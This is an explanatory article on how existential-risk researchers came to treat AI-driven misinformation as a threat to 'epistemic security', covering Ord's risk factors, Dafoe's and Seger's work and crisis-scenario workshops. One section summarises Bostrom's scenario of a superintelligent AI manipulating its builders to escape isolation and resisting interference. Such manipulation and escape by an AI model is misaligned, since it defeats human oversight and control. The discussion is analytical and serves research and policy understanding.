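# Epistemic security: how existential-risk researchers framed AI misinformation

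## What are existential risk, risk factors and epistemic security?

Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which its members produce, distribute, acquire and assess reliable information. ("Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge".) Around 2020, researchers who study threats to humanity's survival began to argue that artificial intelligence endangers this ability by making it easy to fake evidence and persuade large numbers of people. They argued that a society that loses this ability will cope badly with the next pandemic or war scare, which makes a global disaster more likely.

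In *Exploring epistemic security*, a 2022 article for *International Security Journal*, Elizabeth Seger asked readers to imagine getting an emergency text message about a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The warning is believable because the news has reported tension between nuclear powers for months. People on social media seem terrified, but many of those profiles belong to bots (accounts run by software). The reader's first thought is that the text could well be fake, and there is no real way to find out.

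If the warning is genuine, some people may still die because they take the text for a hoax, even though the government spotted the danger and told them in time. Their distrust adds to the deaths, though the missile is no more powerful than it would be in a more trusting country. If the text is a hoax, people can still get hurt, because believing in a danger is enough to start a panic. Seger gives the example of an unplanned panic at Oxford Circus in 2017, when two men shouting on a London Underground platform set off a stampede among Christmas shoppers, and false Twitter reports of gunshots made it worse.

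### Sources of risk and risk factors

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) adopted the same definition. Extinction is the most obvious way to destroy that potential, but Ord counts others. In an interview with Andy Fitch, he described a catastrophe that ruins the environment so badly that people remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves no way out.

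"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term that covers very great harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity would recover. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, and humanity recovered. In 2022 the US Congress put both terms into law, and Title 6 of the U.S. Code limits "existential risk" to human extinction. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe would also include a permanent world dictatorship. The distinction between existential and global catastrophic risk matters here because much of the writing on epistemic security deals with pandemics and financial crashes that humanity would very probably survive.

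People in the field usually sort existential risks by source, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, and AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Ord suggested also dividing the total risk by risk factors. A risk factor is a condition that need not destroy humanity's potential by itself, but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to. The standard example is war between great powers. Humanity could survive such a war, but the war would push the countries involved to build more destructive weapons and perhaps use them, and it would destroy the cooperation needed to deal with other dangers.

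In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord proposed a way to measure how much a risk factor contributes to existential risk. For great-power war, the contribution is R − R′, where R is the total existential risk this century and R′ is what the total would be if such a war were ruled out for the next hundred years and nothing else changed. Ord puts R at about one in six and guesses that ruling out great-power war would remove a tenth of it, so the contribution is about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. He thinks all the natural risks together can't come to much more than one in 10,000 per century. On these numbers, somebody working on peace between America and China may be doing more to reduce existential risk than somebody tracking asteroids.

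The numbers are guesses, and the factors' contributions need not add up to the total because the factors overlap. Once great-power war has been removed, for example, removing another source of international tension reduces the risk by less. The size of a factor also depends on the size of the risks it acts on. Ord puts the risk of catastrophe from AI this century at one in ten, so a factor that raised that risk by a tenth would add one percentage point. He puts the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000, so a factor that multiplied it by ten would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

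Climate change is another of Ord's examples, with a rough contribution of between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to existential risk. This is mostly because decades of argument over who should cut emissions would use up the goodwill and attention that governments need for other problems. Theorists of epistemic insecurity describe a similar effect. In their account, it weakens a capacity that people need to deal with any threat, rather than causing a catastrophe directly.

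### What an epistemically secure society does

Seger, Shahar Avin and four co-authors defined that capacity in a 2020 report, developing the definition alongside a series of workshops on imagined crises. They call a society epistemically secure if it reliably averts threats to the production, distribution, acquisition and assessment of reliable information. They summarise the work in *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group that worked with the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory.

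The nuclear text message passes through all four stages. Production is finding something out. Here, analysts do this when they conclude that a strike is likely; in ordinary times, scientists and reporters do it too. Distribution gets the finding to people through phone networks, television and social media. Acquisition is the recipient taking it in, which doesn't happen if the warning sits unread among other notifications. Assessment is the recipient deciding whether to believe it, and is the only stage that fails in Seger's story.

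The definition is about processes, so it does not require people to be right. Early in an epidemic, a public that reasoned sensibly from poor data could hold mistaken beliefs for weeks without any failure of epistemic security. Damage to the means of finding and correcting the mistake would count as a failure. A cause of such damage is called an "epistemic threat". *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023) gives hostile influence operations, the erosion of trust in experts, and extreme polarisation as examples. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, words the definition more loosely, as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information", but the idea is the same.

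Seger also breaks epistemic security into three features, which Trond Arne Undheim names in the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* as information accessibility, information environment safety and information recipient sensitivity. Seger's 2022 article explains the ideas behind these names.

Accessibility is whether people can get good information at all. Seger is optimistic about this because science produces more good information than ever and the internet spreads it faster, so in this respect the world has never been more secure. The problems are with the other two features. An environment is unsafe when falsehoods circulate alongside truths, and the more falsehoods there are, the more people need to be able to tell good sources from bad ones.

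People have limited time, so they rely on shortcuts when deciding what to believe. They are more likely to believe a claim if many others, or people close to them, seem to believe it. These shortcuts usually work well, but they are easy to exploit. For example, a few thousand bots repeating one claim can look like a crowd of people. Becoming more suspicious in general doesn't solve the problem, because someone who disbelieves everything will reject fake alerts but also ignore real ones.

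### Falsehood, fakery and persuasion

People often confuse four terms that recur in this literature. Misinformation is false information, whatever the intent of the person sharing it. Some authors use "misinformation" only for honest mistakes, but the broader definition is useful because people who receive a false claim can seldom tell how it started. Disinformation is false information that somebody spreads on purpose. Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, including deepfakes, which are realistic recordings of things that real people never said or did. Persuasive AI means AI systems that change people's beliefs or behaviour through the content they generate, whether true or false.

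A single scam can involve several of these at once. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) mentions faked videos of trusted figures such as Martin Lewis, a British personal-finance broadcaster, and a victim who put £76,000 into an investment fund that did not exist. Such videos are disinformation in the form of synthetic media. But these terms don't always apply together. A film studio that uses AI to dub an actor into Spanish makes synthetic media and deceives nobody. A man who tells his family about a useless Covid cure he sincerely believes in spreads misinformation without using AI. A chatbot that uses only accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory is a benign example of persuasive AI.

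The last case shows why "fake news" is too narrow a name for the subject. Persuasion can do damage without any false statements if the speaker chooses which facts to present. Seger imagines a campaign of aggressive messaging about rising nuclear danger, used to distract officials from some other threat. Every claim in such a campaign could be true. Often, though, a little truth is mixed with falsehood. In 2019, rumours spread on WhatsApp that Metro Bank, a British lender, was in trouble, and customers withdrew their money. The bank was solvent, but its share price had fallen, which made the rumours believable.

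The volume of information also causes problems. The 2020 report warned that when people have too much to read, they spread their attention thin, and essential information fails to reach everyone who needs it. It also warned that publishers competing for the remaining attention start to trade accuracy for excitement. A lack of information can be as harmful. Before the riots that began in Southport in July 2024, officials were slow to release facts about a violent attack, and people filled the gap with invented stories about the attacker's identity.

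Distrust can be justified and still do harm. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons believe their government is trustworthy. Some of the rest may have excellent reasons, in which case their distrust is a sound judgment about a source, which is what recipient sensitivity is supposed to mean. It will still harm them badly when the government has an accurate warning to give. The reader of the nuclear text is also being reasonable, since doubting a frightening message makes sense where there are many fakes. Telling people to be more trusting would be bad advice until the messages are more trustworthy.

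Scholars of political communication have been making a similar shift. In *Epistemic Vulnerability*, Labarre (2025) criticizes researchers for mostly studying such threats one at a time. Labarre proposes a framework that departs from the traditional focus on falsehoods and includes an index for measuring the health of a whole news environment.

If lies, selective truths, overload, silence and warranted suspicion all count as threats to epistemic security, it is hard to name a social problem that doesn't. Ord anticipated this problem with risk factors in general, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the concept was dangerous. Even better education would probably lower existential risk a little, so people who care about extinction could easily drift into generic good works that plenty of others already support, and neglect the specific dangers that hardly anyone is working on. Epistemic security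 looks quite vulnerable to this objection. Answering it requires explaining how a given threat to public knowledge would lead to a given catastrophe.

### The argument as a chain

In short, the argument is that AI changes the information people get, public reasoning gets worse, the collective response to threats weakens, and catastrophe becomes more likely. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), written by a co-author of the 2020 report, makes the second half of this argument, saying that even if it were clear how to save the world, a degraded information ecosystem could prevent it from happening.

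Chains like this sound stronger than they are. If each of four steps has a 70% chance of being true, assuming the steps before it are true, the whole chain has only a 24% chance. Wiblin similarly remarked to Ord that when a story involves several things going wrong, each added detail makes it more vivid, and so more believable, but less probable. This doesn't refute the argument, since even a modest chance of worsening a very large risk can be worth a lot of effort to prevent, but it does mean that each link needs its own evidence.

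To establish the first link, researchers need to weigh AI fakes against AI's help with translating, summarising and checking facts, and compare the result with what human propagandists and social media were already doing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesise that effects of AI which researchers have already documented could act as existential risk factors, even without human-level AI. They also grant that AI could do a great deal to help with existential risks, and they leave the net effect for others to work out.

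The second link requires evidence that people's judgment suffers, since people can see a fake without believing it. Seger relies less on this link than one might expect. The 2023 paper rests its case on a rising threshold, the level of epistemic security that a society needs to handle the risks it faces. That case does not depend on things being especially dire now or about to get much worse.

The third link is intuitive. Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argue that people are less likely to act together if they share no belief about what the crisis is or whether the proposed response works. But people sometimes follow rules they complain about, and governments sometimes act without agreement, so the link needs to be tested against the history of actual emergencies.

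The last link is the hardest to test, because there are no past existential catastrophes to study. Ord told Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials to pin down a one-in-a-hundred chance. With no trials, people have to estimate the probability by reasoning from the best evidence they have, with much less certainty than scientists are used to.

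## How did existential-risk researchers come to study public misinformation?

Researchers who worried about AI and human survival used to think mostly about machines much cleverer than people, and ordinary misinformation had no obvious place in that work. The best-known statement of this worry is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), a history of the field, summarizes the reasoning of that period: progress in AI will at some point jump and produce a machine able to dominate the rest of the world; almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to grab resources and resist interference; so unless its builders are very careful, building it will end in an existential catastrophe.

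### Persuasion by a superintelligent machine

Bostrom did write about persuasion. Chapter 6 of the book is about "superpowers", skills at which a machine might become so much better than everyone else that it could take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading guide to the chapter, lists six: improving its own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, inventing technology and making money. Social manipulation would let the machine win support, steer people's decisions and escape human control. For example, a machine kept on an isolated computer might persuade one of its builders to connect it to the internet.

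A machine in that position may only have to convince one person, once, and it hardly matters how well informed everyone else is. When ordinary AI damages public debate, the software has no plan of its own, the audience is millions of people, and the harm builds up over years. Any catastrophe that follows has a separate cause, such as a pandemic that a divided country handles badly.

The two problems also need different remedies. Giving a machine safe goals, or keeping it off the internet, would deal with the manipulative AI Bostrom described, but it wouldn't stop a propagandist from using a text generator that follows instructions. Readers of *Superintelligence* therefore had little reason to study newspapers or elections, even if the book gave them reason to fear persuasion by machines.

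### Persuasion by governments and attackers

In 2017 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a talk called *Governing the AI Revolution*. One slide lists extreme challenges that AI could pose in the near term. Under "Surveillance and Control" he put "tailored persuasion", between the intimate profiling of individuals and repression with autonomous weapons. He also mentioned information operations as a source of military advantage, and the manipulation of social networks as one of the narrow AI abilities that could transform society. These are only phrases on slides, but they show that Dafoe treated persuasion mainly as something a government would do to people it wanted to control or defeat.

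In *AI Governance*, a long research agenda, Dafoe (2018) argued that "scalable and effective persuasion", together with lie detection, constant surveillance and cheap autonomous weapons, could "radically shift power to states". Dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to repress people for them, and autonomous weapons could remove that check. Dafoe called the possible result robust totalitarianism. He listed it as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, along with great-power war, superhuman AI with the wrong goals, and competition that gradually forces everyone to sacrifice what they value.

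Poor public reasoning isn't on that list. The argument linking persuasion to catastrophe had fewer steps in 2018, because a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever overthrow would itself count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition.

Still, the agenda contains some pieces of the later argument. Dafoe thought that AI filters might sort people into political bubbles, or might help them avoid unreliable news and find counter-arguments. He described AI-enabled influence campaigns as a near-term security problem that resembled a "lite" version of bigger problems to come. He also gave a strategic reason for studying how AI affects forms of government. AI could change the character of the American and Chinese governments, which will have a lot of say over AI. But he added that questions about domestic politics generally matter less if human-level AI arrives within ten years, presumably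 because slow political changes would not have time to do much.

In the same year, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) looked at attackers more generally. It reported on a workshop held in Oxford in February 2017 and the research that followed. Its 26 authors included Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and Dafoe. The group considered threats to digital, physical and political security. The political threats covered surveillance, persuasion (such as targeted propaganda) and deception (such as manipulated videos). They thought these threats were most serious in authoritarian states, but warned that AI could also "undermine the ability of democracies to sustain truthful public debates".

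*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* explains how AI changes threats, and its explanation applies quite easily to propaganda. AI lowers the cost of attacks that used to need a lot of skilled labour, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. It also makes new attacks possible. With enough data on people's moods and beliefs, a propagandist could tailor each message to its reader, which human writers could not do for a whole country. The report also predicts that AI-enabled attacks will be hard to trace. It may treat falsehood as a kind of attack because the experts at its workshop came from AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism.

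Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases where somebody uses AI to undermine someone else's security. They excluded indirect effects on society and harm from the interaction of people who mean no harm, although they called such threats "real, important, and urgent". Their scope therefore includes a fake video of a minister, but not the indirect effect of people ceasing to believe genuine videos because fakes have become common. It also excludes a news feed that spreads angry rumours simply because people click on them.

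### Harm without a culprit

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) gave the excluded cases their own category. At the time, most people sorted risks from AI into misuse, where somebody uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, and so to whoever took it. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises because a technology changes the environment in which people make decisions.

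Their historical example is the railway timetables of 1914, though they admit that historians still argue about how much these mattered. On one well-known interpretation, Europe's interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Nobody misused the trains, and they didn't malfunction.

A more recent example shows that an apparent accident can have structural causes. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed somebody, and commentators blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the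 project. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggested distinguishing structural risks from others by asking what would change if one person had behaved differently. Taking a weapon away from a terrorist may prevent an attack, but a structural risk stays about the same whatever any one person does. They compared this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

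Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not apply the idea to public debate. Their structural examples are nuclear deterrence, cyber conflict, monopoly, job losses and privacy, and they mention deepfakes only under misuse. But misinformation meets their test rather well. Suppose a country bans its most prolific liar from every social network. Others still have the same cheap tools, the networks still earn money from whatever holds people's attention, and readers still can't tell which videos are real. In slides from 2019, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe listed eight structural sources of risk, including diffuse harms, unclear responsibility and competitive incentives, all of which describe online misinformation well. The same slides list "Influence" as a political challenge separate from "Surveillance and control", the heading under which he had put persuasion two years earlier.

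The new category of structural risk gave researchers in a field devoted to extinction a reason to study misinformation. No single lie or liar plausibly threatens humanity, so researchers who looked only for malicious people and faulty machines would find little reason to study the subject. Structural risk let them study the combined damage of many small causes. It also gave them a reason to bring in more social scientists and historians, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe asked, because scholars in those fields are used to explaining how wars and segregation can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

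The fit isn't perfect, because a troll farm has an employer who could shut it down, and many falsehoods spread through a mixture of malice, carelessness and bad incentives. The concept was hard enough to grasp that Jess Whittlestone, one of the historians of the field, later helped write *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post for people who wanted to understand it better. Accepting long, indirect chains of causes also risks lending credibility to weak ones.

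### Dafoe's argument about democracies

By September 2020, Dafoe was connecting public debate to existential risk. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title as the 2018 agenda, described three ways to think about advanced AI: as one superintelligent agent, as an ecology of AI systems and services, or as a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity. He thought that people who care about extinction tend to choose the first because it shows concretely how humans could lose all power. The other two draw attention to structural risks and risk factors.

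He defended work on risk factors with an analogy to cancer. Someone who wants to prevent cancer may do more good by investing in policies to reduce smoking than in chemotherapy. Being a less direct cause of death than the tumour doesn't make smoking less important.

Dafoe then listed several ways fairly ordinary AI could contribute to existential risk, including nuclear instability, shifts of power between countries, extreme inequality, and races in which everyone cuts corners. Another was damage to public debate, which he covered in only four sentences. He wrote that social media has arguably made political communities more polarised and "untethered from a foundation of agreed facts", and that hostile states have tried to exploit this. Mass manipulation through psychological profiling, of the kind the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica advertised, was "not yet possible" but might be coming.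 If the advanced democracies become worse at deliberating, he argued, they are less likely to shape advanced AI competently.

In 2018, Dafoe mainly feared that persuasion would make a tyrant stronger. In the 2020 version of the argument, catastrophe could happen without a tyrant, because voters and officials in a free country could argue badly and make poor decisions about a dangerous technology. This connects public debate to AI, the largest risk on Ord's list, so even a small effect on that risk could matter.

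The smoking analogy shows that a distant cause can be a better target than a near one, but not that public debate is a good target. Smoking is a good target because researchers have measured how much cancer it causes and know that people can be helped to quit. Nobody had comparable numbers for the effect of public debate on AI policy, and Dafoe didn't offer any. By writing "arguably", he acknowledged that even the first step was in dispute.

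Researchers in this field had reasons for going ahead on thin evidence. In the 2019 slides, Dafoe quoted the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939, when a nuclear chain reaction looked like a 10% possibility. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Szilard's attitude makes sense for one specific danger that physicists can test. It's much harder to apply to risk factors, because work on them can drift into generic good works, as Ord warned. Dafoe saw the problem and wrote that taking more kinds of risk seriously had, if anything, made it harder to set priorities.

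One of Dafoe's premises is now dated. The finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) would have looked like speculation in 2020. Out-persuading experts in text conversations is still some way from manipulating a whole population, but the gap is smaller than it was when he wrote.

### Who coined "epistemic security"?

In a footnote to his essay, Dafoe wrote, "I believe Shahar Avin coined this term." He had worked with Avin on the malicious-use report, so he was in a good position to know. People in AI governance probably got the term from Avin, or at least thought they had.

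The footnote can't establish much more than that. Dafoe hedged it and gave no date or document for Avin's first use of the phrase. He also had no reason to check whether anyone in another discipline had used it before. "Epistemic" is a standard word in philosophy, and people attach "security" to food, energy and other things, so someone could easily have combined the two earlier and meant something different. Earlier use elsewhere wouldn't settle who introduced the phrase to this field.

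The Cambridge researchers had also discussed their ideas with Dafoe's group in Oxford before publishing them. Eric Drexler, who had argued that advanced AI will look like a large collection of limited services rather than a single agent, took part in their workshops. His argument is one source of Dafoe's "ecology" picture, and a natural starting point for studying how many ordinary systems together affect a society. One of the people behind the resulting report announced it in a comment under Dafoe's essay. If the term spread through workshops and shared drafts, it may have no clear first use.

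### A small field and a large pandemic

The people involved worked at a few closely connected institutions. At the Future of Humanity Institute, a group interested in politics and policy became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Before the 2018 agenda was finished, Dafoe told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that almost a dozen people there were working on the problem. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) described the field as "in its infancy" and thanked the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding.

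Researchers at CSER in Cambridge did much of the work on epistemic security itself. Avin and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked there, co-wrote the malicious-use report and then, with Seger, the 2020 report. According to CSER, Seger led the epistemic security project in 2020 and later moved to GovAI. Her Cambridge doctorate, in the philosophy of science, compared people's trust in AI systems with lay people's trust in experts. Trust in experts is a large part of epistemic security, so she had relevant training that a machine learning specialist would probably have lacked.

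Dafoe wanted careers like this one. He guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from things other than the written results, such as training junior researchers and bringing in different kinds of expertise. On that view, a project on public knowledge could be worth funding even if its main argument turned out to be weak.

Because the circle was so small, agreement within it isn't strong evidence. Dafoe's essay and the Cambridge report appeared within weeks of each other and make similar claims, but they came from people who had been talking to each other for some time, so they shouldn't count as two independent discoveries. Similar fears existed outside the circle. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, had already called information warfare an existential threat in its own right.

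COVID-19 gave the idea a much larger audience than a small group of specialists could have found alone. By the autumn of 2020, readers had spent months being asked to change their behaviour based on information they couldn't check themselves. The Cambridge team could describe a society that needs reliable information to act together, use the pandemic as an example, and expect everyone to understand, whereas before 2020 they would have had to ask readers to imagine such a situation.

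The pandemic vividly illustrated the connection between public belief and collective action, but it had much less to do with AI. People wrote most of the rumours and false cures of 2020 themselves and spread them through ordinary social media. Dafoe's case didn't rely on the pandemic. His essay mentions COVID-19 once, as an example of research with a well-defined product, a vaccine.

The subject was not central to the field, despite popular interest. In a chapter of nearly 30 pages on the history of AI existential safety, Burden and colleagues give the subject one clause. Their list of possible sources of existential risk other than misaligned AI includes AI "causing a decline in humanity's ability to deliberate competently", with an endnote to the 2020 report. The phrase "epistemic security" does not appear in their main text. They treat nuclear instability about as briefly, so the brevity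 was not specific to misinformation. Most of the chapter is about machines whose goals conflict with ours, which was still what most of the field worked on.

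## What did the crisis-scenario studies do, and how did their idea enter British policy?

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), the 112-page report cited in that endnote, examines what stops a democracy from making good decisions in time during a crisis. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published it on 14 October 2020. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, was a partner, so part of the British state was involved in the idea from early on.

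### Six invented crises

The researchers used invented crises because, as CSER explains, the weak points in a society's information systems are hard to see when life is calm. Staff from CSER and Dstl ran the workshops. The participants, professionals with an interest in misinformation, information technology or crisis response, helped to write and analyse the scenarios. The six scenarios were a global health crisis, a character assassination, a state's fake news campaign, an economic collapse, xenophobic ethnic cleansing, and "epistemic babble", in which the public can no longer tell truth from fiction.

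For each scenario, the group worked out who would be involved. They then looked for weak points in how these people produced and exchanged information, and drew a systems map, a diagram of everyone in the crisis and how they affect each other. On the map for the health crisis, red marks the adversaries, blue marks the groups trying to contain the crisis, and green marks the general public and other interested groups, such as the people the disease affects. Yellow marks possible places to intervene. The researchers also recommend red-teaming, which means going through a scenario from the adversary's point of view and asking where an attack would do the most damage.

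A map is useful here because people who work in one part of a system tend to see only that part. For example, a health ministry may plan an announcement carefully but forget that most people will see it in a news feed, next to a reply calling it a lie.

An article in The Star by one of the team describes how a health crisis could develop even when a vaccine works and nobody lies about it. Suppose a vaccine researcher who is wary of side effects and distrusts the medical authorities says something slightly alarmist in an interview. People share the comment on social media, and it sets off a widespread campaign against the vaccine. Busy readers see that many others, including people in their own online community, seem to believe the warning, and they take this as a reason to believe it too. Health officials give sensible advice to people who no longer trust them. Few democratic governments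 would make the vaccine compulsory, so they have to rely on persuasion. If enough people refuse, the disease keeps spreading, which hurts the vaccinated as well.

The babble scenario also ends with a pandemic in which people can't cooperate, but it is less informative because its premise more or less guarantees that outcome. People who can't tell whether anything they see or hear is reliable will struggle to follow health advice. Officials would want to know how much confusion a country can withstand before cooperation breaks down, and they can't learn that from a scenario that starts with total confusion.

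### What the 2020 study found and recommended

Four themes recurred as the participants mapped the crises. One was that it has become easier to interfere with other people's decisions, on purpose or by accident. The researchers call people who mislead on purpose "adversaries". They call people who spread falsehoods by accident or with good intentions, like the vaccine researcher, "blunderers". The distinction matters for policy because the threat of punishment may deter an adversary but won't deter somebody who believes the claim.

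Another theme is scarce attention, which is an old complaint. The Star's article quotes Vincent of Beauvais, a Dominican friar who in 1255 lamented "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". The participants also worried about insular communities, which form quickly online and reject whatever challenges their views. These communities can make a minority opinion look much more popular than it is. Finally, new technology makes individual sources harder to judge. People listen for hesitation and watch faces to judge whether somebody is honest, but a deepfake lacks the small tics that give a liar away.

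AI is central only to the last of these themes. Social media would produce scarce attention and insular communities even without text generators, although the algorithms that choose what people see are a kind of AI. The 2020 study is therefore better evidence of a worry about modern communications in general than about AI.

The researchers made seven recommendations, including that governments discourage the spread of falsehoods, for example by penalising people who spread them knowingly and fining news organisations that skip basic fact-checking. They wanted to make it easier for the public to recognise trustworthy sources, perhaps by certifying organisations that do all they practicably can to get things right. They also suggested using existing standards from science, journalism and the courts to "signal boost" reliable information without boosting everything else. Finally, they recommended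 monitoring information systems closely so that officials could detect an attack quickly when tensions were high.

The other three recommendations are about expertise. Governments should build up their capacity for systems-mapping and red-teaming, get to know suitable advisers before a crisis starts, and fund research groups and expert networks. So three of the seven recommendations amount to funding or consulting more people like the researchers. That doesn't make them bad advice, because the first day of an epidemic is too late for officials to start looking for a specialist in online rumours.

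Seger and colleagues warned against treating any such list as a set of separate fixes, because they thought narrow fixes might do more harm than good. Societies usually have several weaknesses at once, and these affect each other, so a fix for one can make another worse.

Fines for skipping fact-checks illustrate this warning. They would probably stop some false stories, but they would also make responsible outlets slower. In the first hours of an emergency, people would then hear relatively more from anonymous accounts, which are much harder to fine. Certificates have a different problem, because the people who most need help finding good sources may distrust whoever issues the certificate and treat it as a reason to look elsewhere.

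The warning is sensible, but it makes the advice harder to use, because no government can act on the whole map at once and anyone who dislikes a measure can point to a possible side effect on the map. CSER conceded that the report was unlikely to come close to solving "infodemics" like the one that accompanied COVID-19.

### A bank panic and three other crises

In September 2025 Demos used the approach again with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Turing Institute. According to Seger, they brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government to write and analyse four crisis scenarios. The result, *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, came out on 19 January 2026. Of the six authors named in the newsletter Distillations/Constellations (*dinner parties and information ecosystems*, 2026), only Seger had also worked on the 2020 report.

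Seger tells one of the four stories in detail, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Hostile states spend a long time wearing down confidence in British financial institutions, with exaggerated but plausible reports, trolls and targeted disinformation.
2. Small thefts from bank accounts come to light. The thefts are real, but the attackers present them as evidence of a cover-up, and people stop believing official reassurances.
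3. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, with the help of deepfakes in which trusted financial figures seem to join in.
4. So many customers try to withdraw or transfer money that digital banking systems buckle.
5. One bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, and the public takes this as confirmation that the system is collapsing.

Governments normally use emergency support to stop a panic, but in the scenario's last step it makes the panic worse, because people have already decided what the support means. Unlike a rumour about an earthquake, the rumours can also help cause the disaster they describe. The banks may be in reasonable health at the start, but a bank can't pay all its customers at once, so a false belief that it is failing can make it fail.

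In another scenario, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack. Deepfakes and coordinated disinformation then spread the false claim that a minority community was responsible, leading to retaliatory violence and damaging trust in the authorities. The experts also imagined a breakdown of the legal system, in which corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence make it hard to hold anyone accountable. In the remaining scenario, a foreign technology superpower uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services in Britain. The danger there comes mostly from dependence on foreign suppliers, and would be serious even if every citizen were perfectly informed.

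As in 2020, the experts drew maps and then added possible interventions to them. Seven areas for action came up in all four crises:

- local and regional news
- teaching people to judge media and information
- ways to prove where content came from, such as digital signatures and watermarks
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- managing the risks of AI
- crisis protocols for online platforms
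- preparation by government and regulators

Compared with 2020, this is much closer to a list that a minister could hand out to departments. Seger says there is no simple fix, and warns that symbolic gestures, such as taking government communications off X, shouldn't distract from harder work. She also calls each of the seven areas a massive undertaking. Officials with a limited budget would want to know which to fund first, and an area's relevance to all four scenarios isn't enough to decide that.

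CETaS soon followed with a more specific proposal. It asked the government for a crisis response strategy for AI, because people were using AI tools to spread disinformation and incite violence after events such as terrorist attacks (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). This use of AI resembles the second half of the chemical-attack scenario.

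### What can a scenario prove?

Scenarios like these can show that a disaster is conceivable and reveal practical weaknesses, such as an emergency plan that relies on a message nobody would believe. They can't show how likely the disaster is, because the participants choose what happens next and came to the workshop to study failure.

Seger defends the bank-panic scenario by saying that each step has real precedents. She cites the 2019 rumours about Metro Bank, the ageing computer systems of British banks and AI agents that now outperform highly skilled hackers. These support individual steps, but not the sequence. The Metro Bank panic is a precedent for the scenario's beginning, but it is also evidence against the ending, because it passed without bringing down the bank or the financial system.

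She also writes that if the crash hasn't happened yet, it is because the right factors haven't combined, not because the scenario is unrealistic. That may be true, but one could say the same of almost any disaster that hasn't happened. If the absence of a crash can never count against the scenario, we can't test the scenario against experience.

The bank panic scenario can still be a good drill, even though that exact sequence is improbable. Bank runs can start in many ways, and a country that prepares for one of them is probably better prepared for others.

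Workshops can get closer to probabilities by asking participants for them. The Open Nuclear Network (ONN) held a workshop on disinformation and international crises that also used red-teaming, but added a forecasting tournament and "conditional forecasting", in which participants estimated the chance of escalation under different scenarios. For the bank panic, participants could estimate how likely a mass withdrawal is if a hostile campaign uses deepfakes, and how likely it is if the same campaign doesn't. The difference would be an estimate of how much deepfakes add to the risk, much like Ord's subtraction for great-power war. The answers would still be opinions, but other people could check some of them later and see which experts forecast well.

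Seger's one claim about track record is that similar approaches by the authors have "previously been predictive", anticipating communication failures during COVID-19 and dynamics resembling those of the Southport riots. If this is right, it is a serious point in favour of the method.

The COVID-19 part is hard to accept as it stands, because the 2020 report came out seven months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and CSER presented it at the time as a study with obvious lessons for "the current COVID-19 pandemic". The workshops took place before the report came out, so the participants may well have imagined their health crisis before the real one. The evidence for that would be a dated and fairly specific record of what they expected. Expecting rumours about cures and vaccines during an epidemic isn't much of a prediction, since there had been plenty of vaccine scares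 before.

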